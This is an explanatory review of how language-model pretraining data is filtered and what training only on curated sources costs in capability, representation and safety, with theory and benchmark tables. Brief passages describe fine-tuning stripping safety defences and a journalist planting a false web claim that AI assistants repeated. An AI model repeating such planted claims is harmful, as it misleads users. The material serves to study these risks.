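# The costs of training AI only on curated, trusted sources

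## What it means to train only on trusted sources

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting text. Developers train it on trillions of words, and the information it can provide, its style and the views it can express depend heavily on those words. Most of the text comes from the open web, which contains encyclopedias and court rulings but also spam, abuse and errors. One remedy is to train only on curated sources, such as reference works, peer-reviewed papers, edited journalism, official documents and other vetted material.

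Training only on trusted sources has drawbacks. A model that learns from less text may be less capable, and a narrower selection leaves out some people and opinions. A model trained without harmful material also may not be safer in every respect. The size of these drawbacks is mostly an empirical question, and the evidence is uneven.

### How a model gets its text

Collection starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the archive is not a random sample of the internet. It grew from a list of starting addresses that volunteers contributed in 2008, and it skews heavily towards English.

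Some companies also run their own crawlers. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes ClaudeBot, which "where appropriate" follows site owners' instructions to stay away, and which respects paywalls and password protection. So a crawl of the open web already lacks much edited journalism and scholarship, unless the developer gets it another way. Anthropic also lists private datasets and text generated by other models among the training data for its Fable 5 model.

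Cleaning comes next. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because the institute released the data along with the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. They cut these to 38.8 billion by blocking spam and adult sites, applying rules about length, symbols and repetition, and using a language detector to keep only English pages. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then sorted these into 24 topics, ranked them by quality within each topic, dropped low-ranked pages and repeated some of the best ones up to seven times.

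Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts it to reduce its errors. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages supplied 76% of them and academic PDFs about 14%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks, which many people would name first as trusted sources, supplied 0.04%. A shorter stage on 100 billion tokens followed, with more mathematics, code and question answering.

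The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant. In post-training, developers teach it to do so by showing it example conversations, training it to favour better answers over worse ones, and rewarding it for correct results. They also teach it to refuse some requests. Data for this stage is often already narrow. Ziems and colleagues note that Peking University built one well-known safety dataset with 28 in-house annotators. The dispute over trusted sources is therefore mainly about pretraining.

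Text can also reach a model after all training has ended. In retrieval, software fetches documents when a user asks a question, and the model uses them to answer. This doesn't change what the model learned in training.

### Four practices that share a name

"Curated data" can refer to any of four practices, and they differ a great deal in what they let through.

A source allowlist names the sources a developer approves and excludes all others. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest public examples, eight terabytes of text from 30 sources that are either in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share them. The team rejected OpenAlex, a big index of scholarly work, because they could not rely on its licence information. For ordinary web pages, they searched for Creative Commons marks, then checked the thousand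 largest domains by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything on the site.

A quality classifier selects pages that resemble a reference set. Developers choose the set, train a small model to tell it apart from the raw crawl, and keep the pages with the highest scores. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune et al., 2026) lists GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM among the models whose developers did this, often with Wikipedia or books as the reference. Olmo 3's reference set instead consists of answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, plus three collections of chatbot instructions and conversations. Nobody vets the pages that pass, so an anonymous blog post gets in if it reads like a clear explanation, whether or not the explanation is right.

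Removal filters take the opposite approach and keep every document that isn't flagged. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that knew little biology useful for making weapons. They compiled a list of technical terms and, in the strict version, deleted every document that contained two or more of them, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a trained classifier rechecked the flagged documents from a late training stage and restored those it classified as harmless. The filters did not target falsehoods about subjects such as history or nutrition, so those stayed in the data.

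Finally, an allowlist can apply only to retrieval, restricting what a system consults and cites but not what its model learned in training. The University of Iceland runs Evrópuvefur, a public service that answers questions about the European Union. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared a version that could consult only about 670 vetted articles with one that searched the open web. Both versions used Google's Gemini models, whose training the university did not control.

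A source allowlist for training is the strictest of these methods because it excludes every source not on the list and affects what the model learns. In practice, developers combine the methods. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a web pipeline with a blocklist of malicious domains, a classifier for prohibited content and two quality models. Even the Common Pile was filtered for quality and toxicity before training. Its list selects sources by licence, so it admits material no editor has checked, including Stack Exchange answers, GitHub comments and two decades of chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system.

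### Why developers narrow their data

Money is the first reason. Every token costs computing power, so a page of junk takes up room that a useful page could have had. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, matched the overall benchmark score of a model trained on DCLM, a widely used filtered web corpus, with 34.4% less training compute. Reflection, the company behind the Beam model, reports a similar gain in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company measures a change by its compute efficiency:

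compute efficiency = compute the old recipe would need to reach the new result ÷ compute the new recipe used

On general web text, training on data selected by DCLM's quality classifier would have taken 35% more compute to match the results from Reflection's own classifier. In smaller experiments, Nait Saada and colleagues kept smaller and smaller fractions of a crawl and found that accuracy on school science questions generally rose, though with a mathematical reference set it fell again once the fraction became too small.

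These gains are real, but they were mostly measured by comparing one filter with another. FLUX's selling point, for example, is that it keeps more text than rival pipelines while cleaning it better. That supports careful filtering, but hardly supports training only on a short list of sources.

The second reason is that the web contains harmful and false text. Ziems and colleagues report that hate speech and sexually explicit material are common in large crawls. A model trained to predict such text learns to produce it, and it picks up false claims the same way. Developers can try to suppress these behaviours in post-training, but O'Brien and colleagues observe that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo existing defences. That weakness matters most for models whose weights anyone can download and modify. If the model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker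 has to teach it from scratch. This is probably the best safety argument for curation, and it does not depend on the model behaving well.

Web data can also contain planted text, because anyone can publish a page for a crawler to collect. Einarsson and colleagues describe a journalist who posted an invented claim on a personal page and saw mainstream AI assistants repeat it as fact within a day. The speed suggests that the assistants found the claim through live search, since training takes far longer. But training is vulnerable too, because it uses billions of pages that no person has read. A system restricted to approved sources would not have fetched the journalist's page.

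The last reason is permission. Copyright covers much of the web, and Kandpal and colleagues describe lawsuits that could bring billions of dollars in damages, takedown notices against an earlier public dataset, and a sharp rise from mid-2023 in the number of websites that block AI crawlers. A developer who uses only licensed text can publish the whole training set for outsiders to inspect. This restriction need not make models much weaker, since models trained on the Common Pile compete with Llama 1 and 2 at the same size and a similar training budget.

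### What "trusted" can mean

The arguments above use "trusted" in different senses. A source may deserve trust because its claims are accurate, it is well written, its licence allows training on it, it is safe to learn from, or an institution has approved it. People who call for "trusted data" often have one of these qualities in mind and assume that a source with that quality has the others too.

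Whether a text is free to use is a separate question from whether it is accurate. The Common Pile includes books published in the United States before 1929, which are out of copyright there. A medical handbook from 1910 would qualify. It would probably be well written and professionally edited, and a medical college of the day may have recommended it, but much of its advice would be wrong and some of it dangerous. The Common Pile also leaves out conversations from Hacker News, a forum where programmers discuss technology, because they carry no open licence, even though many contain sound technical comment.

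Even "well written" is hard to define. Reflection's team hand-picked a small set of pages that it considered clearly good or clearly bad, including some well-written pages on taboo subjects, and tested how often a classifier ranked a good page above a bad one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores of 0.65 for DCLM's classifier, 0.52 for FineWeb-Edu's and 0.91 for Reflection's own, where guessing would score 0.50. The company chose these pages to be hard and had a product to promote, so the test overstates how badly the older classifiers do on ordinary pages. Still, it suggests that two widely used quality scores measure something other than what a careful reader would call quality.

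Another difficulty with official approval is deciding who gives it. Einarsson and colleagues note that people disagree about whether an AI provider should decide which sources count as trustworthy, because checking sources can become editorial control.

### Three costs and how researchers measure them

The first cost is capability, meaning what the model knows and can do. Researchers often track it with validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens,

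loss = −(1/N) × the sum, over all tokens, of log p(token given the tokens before it)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. At one quarter the loss is 1.39. Lower is better. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) relies mainly on this measure because it tracks performance on practical tasks and fluctuates less than the usual question sets, probably because those are small.

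Loss depends on which unseen text someone chooses for the test, and this weakness matters a lot for models trained only on trusted sources. A model trained on encyclopedias will predict encyclopedias well and forum arguments badly, and the loss does not show which of the two should count.

Benchmarks, the other common measure, are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. MMLU, a well-known one, asks multiple-choice exam questions with four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Small differences in score are weak evidence, especially near that floor. In the FLUX experiments, a model with three billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 32.14% on MMLU and the DCLM model it was compared with scored 31.98%, a gap of only 0.16 percentage points. Benchmark scores can also improve while loss gets worse. When Nait Saada and colleagues filtered more strictly, their models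 often answered more science questions correctly but got worse at predicting the reference set that had guided the filter.

The second cost, representation, has no standard measure. Researchers check whose pages a filter removes, test models in different languages and dialects, and compare a model's stated opinions with those of real populations. According to Ziems and colleagues, a filter modelled on Wikipedia will mostly preserve Standard American English written in the third person and in a neutral, semi-formal register. Few people talk in that style, and very few use it to describe their own lives.

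The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfills. Reflection reports that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, which puts its rate at roughly 11%. A model that refused everything would score zero, so it also matters how often the model answers harmless requests. Beam answered 81.5% of them. Neither figure isolates the effect of curation, because Reflection removed sexual content and sensitive personal data before training but also put the model through extensive safety post-training.

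That problem of attribution limits the evidence, but a larger limit is that most studies concern partial filtering. They compare two classifiers, or delete one kind of text and keep the rest of the web. The Common Pile comes closer to a strict allowlist than most, but it selects text by licence rather than by accuracy. Any conclusion about training only on vetted sources therefore requires extrapolation, which can be considerable. Olmo 3's data pool held 3.69 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks. A developer who accepted nothing else would have to repeat them about 1,600 times to fill the same training run. A sensible allowlist would be far longer, with books, journals and public records, but an experiment that deletes 8% of a web crawl is still weak evidence of how a model trained on such a list would perform.

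## What theory predicts about discarding data

Few experiments come close to a strict allowlist, so it is useful to understand why discarding text should help or hurt a model. The available theory is simple, and most of it concerns models far simpler than a language model. Still, it is fairly definite about what a quality filter selects and when a model is better off without the text the filter removes.

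### What a quality classifier ranks

Nait Saada and colleagues work out what a quality classifier's score means. Let p_ref(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the reference set, and p_crawl(x) the probability of drawing it from the raw crawl. Training uses equal numbers of documents from each. For an ideal classifier, the score is the probability that x came from the reference set, which Bayes' rule gives as

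s(x) = ½ p_ref(x) / (½ p_ref(x) + ½ p_crawl(x)) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_crawl(x))

Dividing top and bottom by p_crawl(x) turns this into

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), where r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_crawl(x)

The score increases with r, so sorting documents by score is the same as sorting them by r. To rank highly, a document therefore has to be more typical of the reference set than of the crawl, not just similar to the reference set.

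Suppose a page from a regional newspaper has p_ref = 0.010 and p_crawl = 0.020, while a page of legal boilerplate has p_ref = 0.004 and p_crawl = 0.001. (Real probabilities for single documents would be tiny, but only the ratio matters.) The newspaper page scores 0.010/0.030 = 0.33 and the boilerplate scores 0.004/0.005 = 0.80. A developer who discards pages scoring below 0.5 keeps the boilerplate and drops the newspaper page, even though the latter is two and a half times as likely under the reference set. Importance sampling, a rival method for making the selected text match the reference set, would rank the newspaper page higher.

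The newspaper page scores lower because the web has so much writing like it. The same penalty applies to anything common in the crawl, such as local news, hobbyists' advice or people's accounts of their own lives, even when the reference set contains some of it and nobody considers it inferior. In practice, developers usually keep a top-scoring fraction of the crawl instead of cutting at a score of 0.5, which changes how many pages they keep but not how the pages rank.

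This also explains why stricter filtering often made models worse at predicting the reference set. Relative to the reference set, the filter gives each document a weight proportional to 1/r(x) if r(x) clears the cut-off, and zero otherwise. It therefore drops every reference-like page that is also common on the web and over-represents pages that only just pass. Nait Saada and colleagues think this is mostly good. They reason that the crawl is full of noise, so reference documents that resemble it are probably the weaker ones, and their training runs did show gains on benchmarks. Their reasoning seems right for garbled text but is less convincing for a plain report of a council meeting.

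Real classifiers also fall short of the ideal. OpenOrca, one of the reference sets, is a collection of chatbot instructions and answers. Its documents are shorter than those in the crawl, and the classifier learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality. Adjusting the lengths of the reference documents did not fix this bias, which went away only when the researchers matched lengths on the crawl side.

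A source allowlist doesn't penalize common writing, because it doesn't compare pages with the crawl. If the regional newspaper is on the list, its pages stay. The harm from an allowlist depends instead on how the missing sources would have affected the model.

### Unfamiliar text and wrong text

During pretraining, the input x is the text so far and the output y is the next token. Training text can differ from the text a developer cares about in two ways. The inputs may be unfamiliar while the right continuation for each input stays the same, so p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. A forum thread about tractor repair looks very different from an encyclopedia, but it need not contradict one. Or the same input may come with a different continuation, so p(y | x) changes. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* gives the example "The capital of France is Copenhagen",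 which will teach a model the wrong capital if the model reads it often enough.

A large model that can recognise a document as odd can learn to predict that kind of document without changing its predictions for other kinds. In the experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, large enough models coped even with documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. The advantage from shuffled text disappeared only at the first token, because the model has read nothing at that point and cannot know whether the document is shuffled. Normal and shuffled documents therefore present the same input with different continuations. The researchers do not expect larger models to do better on this token.

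There is no such way around wrong continuations, so it matters how common they are. In a small check reported in the same paper, researchers took exam questions from MMLU, searched Common Crawl for documents with matching keywords, and had a language model judge whether each document supported or refuted the correct answer. Astronomy questions had an average of 2.03 supporting documents and 0.14 refuting ones, while medical genetics questions had 2.80 and 0.23. These results are reassuring about textbook knowledge, but the balance could be quite different for topics like vaccines or elections, where more people have a reason to spread falsehoods.

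An appendix to the paper derives a condition for when a filter improves the answer to a question. Imagine that a model answers by weighing the training passages most similar to the question, and let P be the share of that weight on the correct answer. If a filter keeps a fraction a of the correct passages and a fraction b of the wrong ones, the correct share becomes

P·a / (P·a + (1 − P)·b)

This is higher than P only if b is smaller than a. Suppose 900 passages are right and 100 are wrong. A filter that keeps half of the right ones and a tenth of the wrong ones leaves 450 right and 10 wrong, which raises the correct share from 90% to 98%. Another filter selects for polish and keeps 18 right passages and 5 wrong ones. It removes 95% of the errors, but the correct share falls from 90% to 78%.

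Vetting by editors and reviewers lowers *b*, but a strict allowlist also makes *a* very small. On an obscure question it may leave no relevant passage, so the model has to guess. The number of errors a filter removes is therefore a poor measure of whether it makes a model more accurate.

Copenhagen is also a special case because everyone who gets the capital wrong gives the same wrong answer. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how much this matters. The main experiment used 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version, while in the other a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions for a given type of problem. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability that a trained model gave to it and to every wrong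 solution the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the training frequencies would score 50%.

When the false solutions contained random errors, the largest model in this experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution a 59.0% share. Smaller models showed no preference for it. When the false solutions followed a consistent false rule, no model preferred the correct one. Its share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, falling below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. In a further experiment with models of 418 million to about 3 billion parameters, the correct share fell from about 55% to about 43% when the models could learn which error would appear.

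The effect is modest, and one kind of false rule, which corrupted only a single multiplication, did slightly worse than the truth. The experiment also used equal numbers of true and false examples, whereas on most subjects true claims probably outnumber false ones on the web. Even so, the results suggest that vetting has most to offer against a coherent false doctrine, whose errors don't cancel out, provided the vetters don't share the doctrine. Removing scattered errors gains little because they already partly cancel out.

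### Room in the model

The claim that a large model can keep unrelated kinds of text apart has a mathematical version, also in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. It uses about the simplest network there is, one that predicts a vector of outputs y by multiplying a vector of inputs x by a matrix UVᵀ of rank r. The rank is the number of independent input-output patterns the matrix can hold, and it stands in for the size of the model. The data come from k tasks, which one can think of as kinds of text. Task i turns up with probability p_i and follows one pattern:

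y = u_i v_iᵀ x + noise

The key assumption is that the tasks have orthogonal inputs. If C_i is the average of x xᵀ within task i, then tr(C_i C_j) = 0 for any two different tasks, so inputs from one task have no component in the directions that another task uses. Adding all the patterns together gives a single matrix, M = u_1v_1ᵀ + … + u_kv_kᵀ, that produces the correct output for every task, because on inputs from task i all the other terms are zero.

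The remaining question is how well a matrix of limited rank can imitate M. Let C = p_1C_1 + … + p_kC_k, and let σ_1 ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ be the positive singular values of MC^½. These measure how strong each independent pattern is, allowing for how often it occurs, and there are at most k of them. The lowest average squared error that a model of rank r can reach is

σ²_(r+1) + … + σ²_ρ + the noise

If r is at least ρ, the sum is empty and only the noise remains, so the tasks do not interfere. If r is smaller, the model captures the strongest patterns and loses the rest.

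Suppose 30% of the data is useful text and 70% is junk, with one equally strong pattern in each and nothing in common between them. The squared singular values are then 0.3 and 0.7, so a rank-1 model learns only the junk. If a developer removes the junk, the same model learns the useful text perfectly. A rank-2 model learns both patterns from the unfiltered data, so filtering doesn't help it.

This explains why junk might stop hurting as models grow, but not why discarded text might help, since the rank-2 model predicts useful text equally well with or without the junk. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the main benefit of discarded text, which is more evidence about language and the world.

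Assuming orthogonality also ignores the vocabulary, grammar and subject matter that real kinds of text share. An advert for a miracle cure and a medical review both use the word "treatment", and a model may represent them with overlapping features, a problem known as entanglement. In the Copenhagen case the overlap is total, because the two tasks have the same inputs but different outputs. The best the matrix can do is predict a weighted average of the two answers, and increasing its rank doesn't help. A language model may have clues about which answer is wanted, such as the style of a hoax site, but a user's bare question contains none of them.

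Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming orthogonal inputs, though they do assume that the curated data and the web text contain no information in common. They treat a model as having a fixed capacity of M bits, which training spends wherever each bit lowers the total loss most. Web text has diminishing returns: the more bits already spent on it, the less the next one achieves. A fact from a curated source has a fixed return that depends on how often the fact appears. In a small model every bit does more good on web text, so the model learns none of the curated facts. Above a certain size it starts to learn them. The lowest frequency at which a model can pick up a fact is

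f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

where α describes how fast the loss on web text falls with model size. The theory predicted an exponent of about 1.28, and experiments gave 1.15. At the measured rate, doubling a model lets it learn facts that are about 2.2 times rarer.

The switch can be abrupt. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into educational web text and trained a model with 410 million parameters. When biographies made up 30% of the mixture, the model memorised almost none of them. At 40%, it got about 80% of the details right. Longer training did not make up for a low share of biographies. A model with 70 million parameters saw each biography around 3,000 times in a 20% mixture and still learned almost nothing from them.

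For a small model, then, sprinkling trusted text into a huge crawl may achieve nothing, while cutting the crawl back could make that text count. A model that trains on nothing but curated facts has no such threshold to cross. If the facts contain H bits in total and each appears with frequency p, its loss is

loss = constant + p × max(H − M, 0)

Each added bit of capacity lowers the loss until M reaches H, when the model has learned everything in the source. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect a strict allowlist to be a greater disadvantage as models grow. However, the formula treats a source as a list of unrelated facts, while a good textbook also contains methods that a model can apply elsewhere.

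### When cleaning labels helps

Statisticians face a version of the same problem when several people label each example in a dataset. Dataset creators usually take a majority vote and publish one clean label per example. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares training on these clean labels with training on all the raw ones.

If the model correctly describes how labellers make mistakes, training on raw labels works better than training on majority votes. With m labellers, the variance of the estimated classifier shrinks in proportion to 1/m for raw labels, but only 1/√m for majority votes. Going from one labeller to sixteen would therefore cut the variance roughly sixteenfold with raw labels and fourfold with majority votes. The model trained on raw labels is also calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often labellers agree. A majority vote makes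 a 9–7 split look the same as a 16–0 split, so a model trained on votes becomes overconfident, and more labellers make this worse.

Cleaning works better when the model's assumptions about the labelling process are wrong. Training on raw labels then stops improving as labellers are added, while training on majority votes keeps improving at its slower rate. The two methods perform almost equally well on very noisy problems.

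Cheng and colleagues tested the theory on 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, with 39 labels each. Using all the labels improved both accuracy and calibration. In a larger image collection, the labellers all agreed on more than 80% of the pictures, and the choice of method made little difference until the researchers restricted the test to 441 harder ones.

These results concern yes-or-no labels and linear classifiers, which are very different from web text, and a vote combines opinions while an allowlist discards them. The results therefore apply here only by analogy, though the analogy is suggestive. Reference works tend to print the outcome of a dispute and leave out much of the disagreement. By this reasoning, a model trained only on them should do well on settled questions and be overconfident on contested ones. A large model that can represent who believes what could gain more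 from the raw disagreement than a small one that cannot.

### How far the theories agree

The results in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) fit this pattern less well. The authors derive the exact error of a linear classifier when an imperfect selector decides which training examples to keep. They do this for each combination of scarce or abundant data and accurate or inaccurate labels. Keeping every example is best unless data are abundant and labels are accurate, in which case it is best to keep only the hard examples.

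This seems to contradict the idea that filtering is for bad data, mostly because the selector in the four-way comparison chose examples by difficulty and never checked their labels. Dohmatob and colleagues also analyse a selector that rejects labels it classifies as wrong. Curation of that kind can prevent the degradation that training on flawed machine-made data would otherwise cause. In practice, removing falsehoods requires choosing text for its accuracy, which is a different policy from choosing it for its sophistication.

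The theory offers an explanation for some puzzling results from post-training on mathematics. On a competition exam, training on 1,000 examples selected from a pool of 59,000 produced a score of 56.7%, while training on the whole pool produced 53.3%. On the hardest questions, more data did better. A different set of 1,000 examples produced a score of 28.4%, while a million produced 64.9%. On this account, the underlying model was already good at the average question, so a few demanding examples were enough to improve it, but it was weak on the hardest questions and needed many more examples. If that carries over to pretraining, a short list of excellent sources would do the least damage where a model is already strong.

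"Abundant" in this theory means many examples per weight, so a larger model with the same supply of text is closer to the point where discarding data hurts. This agrees with the capacity arguments. Together they predict that filtering should help small models, because junk competes for their limited capacity, and should help models of any size when it removes consistent falsehoods. Discarding text that is merely unfamiliar should do more harm as capacity grows, because a larger model could have learned from it without losing anything else. A strict allowlist removes junk and falsehoods along with unfamiliar text, on a very large scale.

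None of these theories predicts the size at which discarding data starts to do more harm than good, and the trend may be hard to see in practice. Nait Saada and colleagues varied model size and training length to test whether the best cut-off for a quality classifier changed with compute, but found no clear pattern above the noise.

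## Experiments comparing curated, filtered and open training data

To isolate the effect of training data, researchers train several models of the same size on the same number of tokens and change only the text. Together, the main comparisons cover many of the steps from a raw web crawl to a strict list of vetted sources.

Before 2023, many developers mixed web pages with hand-picked collections of books, papers and technical forums, because they expected web pages alone to produce a weaker model. The Pile, a public corpus with 22 components, was built this way. In 2023 Guilherme Penedo and colleagues built RefinedWeb entirely from web pages, using simple rules to drop junk and thoroughly removing duplicates. Models trained on it outperformed models of the same size trained on the Pile.

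The same year, Shayne Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. Filtering for quality raised scores on most tasks even though it left less text, but it also made the models more likely to produce toxic language. Filtering out toxic text reduced toxic output but made the models worse at other tasks. When the team removed one type of source at a time, performance fell most without books or varied web pages. These results suggest that a model benefits from both edited prose and the open web.

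### Why filtered web text can beat its reference set

Nait Saada and colleagues ran their filtering experiments on models with 350 million parameters and left enough text after filtering that no model saw a page twice. Their reference sets included OpenOrca; KnowledgePile, a collection of specialist web pages; and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that they also used as the main test.

As the filter tightened, accuracy on the science questions generally rose, but loss on the reference set usually fell at first and then rose again. The loss kept falling only when ARC-Easy was the reference set. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile as the reference, strict filters could produce models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the whole crawl.

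If a model has learned its training text perfectly, its loss on the reference set has two parts:

loss on reference set = H(ref) + KL(ref ‖ filtered)

H(ref) is the entropy of the reference set, the unpredictability that no model can remove. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the filtered text is from that of the reference set and is zero when the two match. The filter doesn't affect H(ref), so the U-shape means that tightening the filter first brings the training text closer to the reference set and then moves it further away.

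The turn occurs because the classifier penalizes anything common in the crawl. A loose filter mostly discards spam and garbled pages, but a strict one also discards the kind of ordinary prose that reference sets contain. Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by sorting the KnowledgePile documents into ten groups by score. As the filter tightened, loss on the top group fell steadily and loss on the bottom group rose sharply.

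Suppose half of a reference set is worked answers and half is ordinary explanation, and a model trained on the whole crawl has a loss of 3.0 on both. A moderate filter might lower the loss on worked answers to 2.7 and leave the loss on explanation at 3.0, which lowers the average to 2.85. A strict filter might lower the loss on worked answers to 2.5 but raise the loss on explanation to 3.7, which raises the average to 3.1.

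The top-scoring group also resembled the science test more closely than the other groups did. Further training on that group improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's performance on ARC-Easy more than training on the same amount of text from the full collection did. A strict filter thus concentrates training on the part of the reference set that helps on the test, so accuracy can rise while loss gets worse. Importance sampling, by contrast, tries to copy the whole reference set. With OpenOrca, it lowered both loss on OpenOrca and accuracy on the test.

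The same mechanism lets a model trained on filtered text outperform one trained on the reference set itself. Most reference sets are too small to train a model on, so the team built a large one by taking the 20% of the crawl that scored highest against OpenOrca. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. The team then used this set as the reference for a second classifier, and a model trained on the top 1% of the new ranking reached 53.8%.

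This is weaker evidence against vetted sources than it seems, because the large reference set was a filtered crawl that no editor had vetted. The experiment therefore compared a loose filter with a strict one. An ideal classifier would not have produced the gain. Every page in the large set is exactly five times as common there as in the crawl, so an ideal classifier would score them all 5/6, and the top 1% would be a random sample of the set. The real classifier was simple, and it presumably gave higher scores to the pages that differed most from the rejected ones.

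Another test in the same paper suggests that classifier scores capture something narrower than quality. If clean text were better in general, a model trained on it should predict messy text at least as well as a model trained on the messy text. This mostly held when the researchers created the messy text by shuffling words within documents, but not when they used classifier scores to separate clean text from messy text. In their summary for the ICML 2026 conference, Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that current filters may not measure quality as directly as people assume. They recommend using small, high-quality collections to guide filtering rather than as training text, because such collections lack diversity.

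### A corpus selected by licence

The Common Pile is the closest thing to a large test of approved sources. Kandpal and colleagues cleaned its 7.6 terabytes down to 1.8, then adjusted the share of each source to produce the training data. Research papers from one large collection made up 27% of the final mixture, Stack Exchange 13%, code 13%, wikis run by the Wikimedia Foundation 9%, and news 0.04%.

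They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from this mixture and from six other corpora, keeping everything else the same. ARC tests school science, and MMLU tests exam knowledge. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most plausible ending to a description of an everyday event, and in PIQA it must choose which of two ways of doing a practical task would work. Scores are percentages.

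| Training text | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M (mostly government documents) | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 36.2 |
| Common Corpus (openly licensed text) | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 37.6 |
| Common Pile mixture | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 40.8 |
| The Pile | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 39.6 |
| OSCAR (lightly filtered web) | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 40.9 |
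| FineWeb (carefully filtered web) | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 43.7 |

The Common Pile matched the best web corpus on science and exam questions, although every MMLU score here is close to chance. It fell about eight points behind on both tests of everyday knowledge. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier research that found HellaSwag scores depend mainly on coverage of topics such as personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports. The Common Pile contains little of this. Leaving out its small collection of exercises that other researchers wrote for training models lowered the HellaSwag score to 37.6 but barely changed most other scores.

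The KL3M result may be better evidence about official sources than the Common Pile result. KL3M accepts so few licences that it contains almost nothing but government documents, and the model trained on it had the lowest average of all. This narrow range is probably the cause. A shortage of text can't explain the result, because KL3M holds about three terabytes and the model was trained on only a small part of it. Official status clearly wasn't enough to make the text good training data, but a developer who also included textbooks, journals and newspapers would surely do better.

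Kandpal and colleagues next trained two models with seven billion parameters, both called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They compared each with older models of the same size and token budget. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, scored by the share of problems a model solves at least once in ten attempts.

| Test | Comma, 1 trillion tokens | Llama 1 | Comma, 2 trillion tokens | Llama 2 |
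|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.4 | 34.8 | 49.8 | 45.8 |
| ARC, harder questions | 52.8 | 44.5 | 45.8 | 48.5 |
| HellaSwag | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 76.2 |
| PIQA | 70.8 | 77.2 | 72.5 | 76.7 |
| HumanEval | 36.5 | 19.9 | 44.2 | 26.1 |
| MBPP | 35.5 | 27.9 | 41.5 | 28.5 |
| Average of eleven tests | 54.7 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 55.8 |

The approved-source model's slightly higher averages depend on the two programming tests. On the other nine tests, the smaller Comma run averages 58.9 and Llama 1 averages 59.9, while the larger run averages 60.6 and Llama 2 averages 62.1. Code and GitHub discussions made up about 19% of the Comma mixture, which probably explains much of the advantage in programming. These comparisons are also less controlled than the earlier ones, because the rival models differed in more than their data.

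Even so, Comma showed the same pattern as the small models. Trained on one trillion tokens, it beat all five models it was compared with on programming and the harder ARC questions, but came last on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday knowledge. Doubling the training did little to close that gap, although the longer run reused the same mixture and repeated some sources up to 16 times. A run designed for two trillion tokens might have done better.

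These experiments don't measure the effect of vetting sources for truth. The Common Pile includes the official record of the British parliament, which shows what politicians said, whether or not it was true. Its news sources include the fact-checking sites Alt News and Factly, but also Tasnim, an Iranian agency with links to the Revolutionary Guards. It lacks most newspapers and recent textbooks, which a list of trusted sources would include. A developer could pay publishers for that material and improve on Comma's factual knowledge. But a trusted list would probably still exclude the missing blogs and hobby sites, since few people would call them authoritative.

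### Removing reputable publishers

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) ran roughly the opposite experiment. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus already filtered for educational value. They then removed every site whose owner had, by January 2025, disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt, the file that states which crawlers may visit a site. This cut the corpus by 8%.

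The sites that lost the most pages were mainly publishers of news, science and health information, which are the kinds of source an allowlist would include first. The experiment therefore shows how much such sources add to what a model can learn from the rest of the web.

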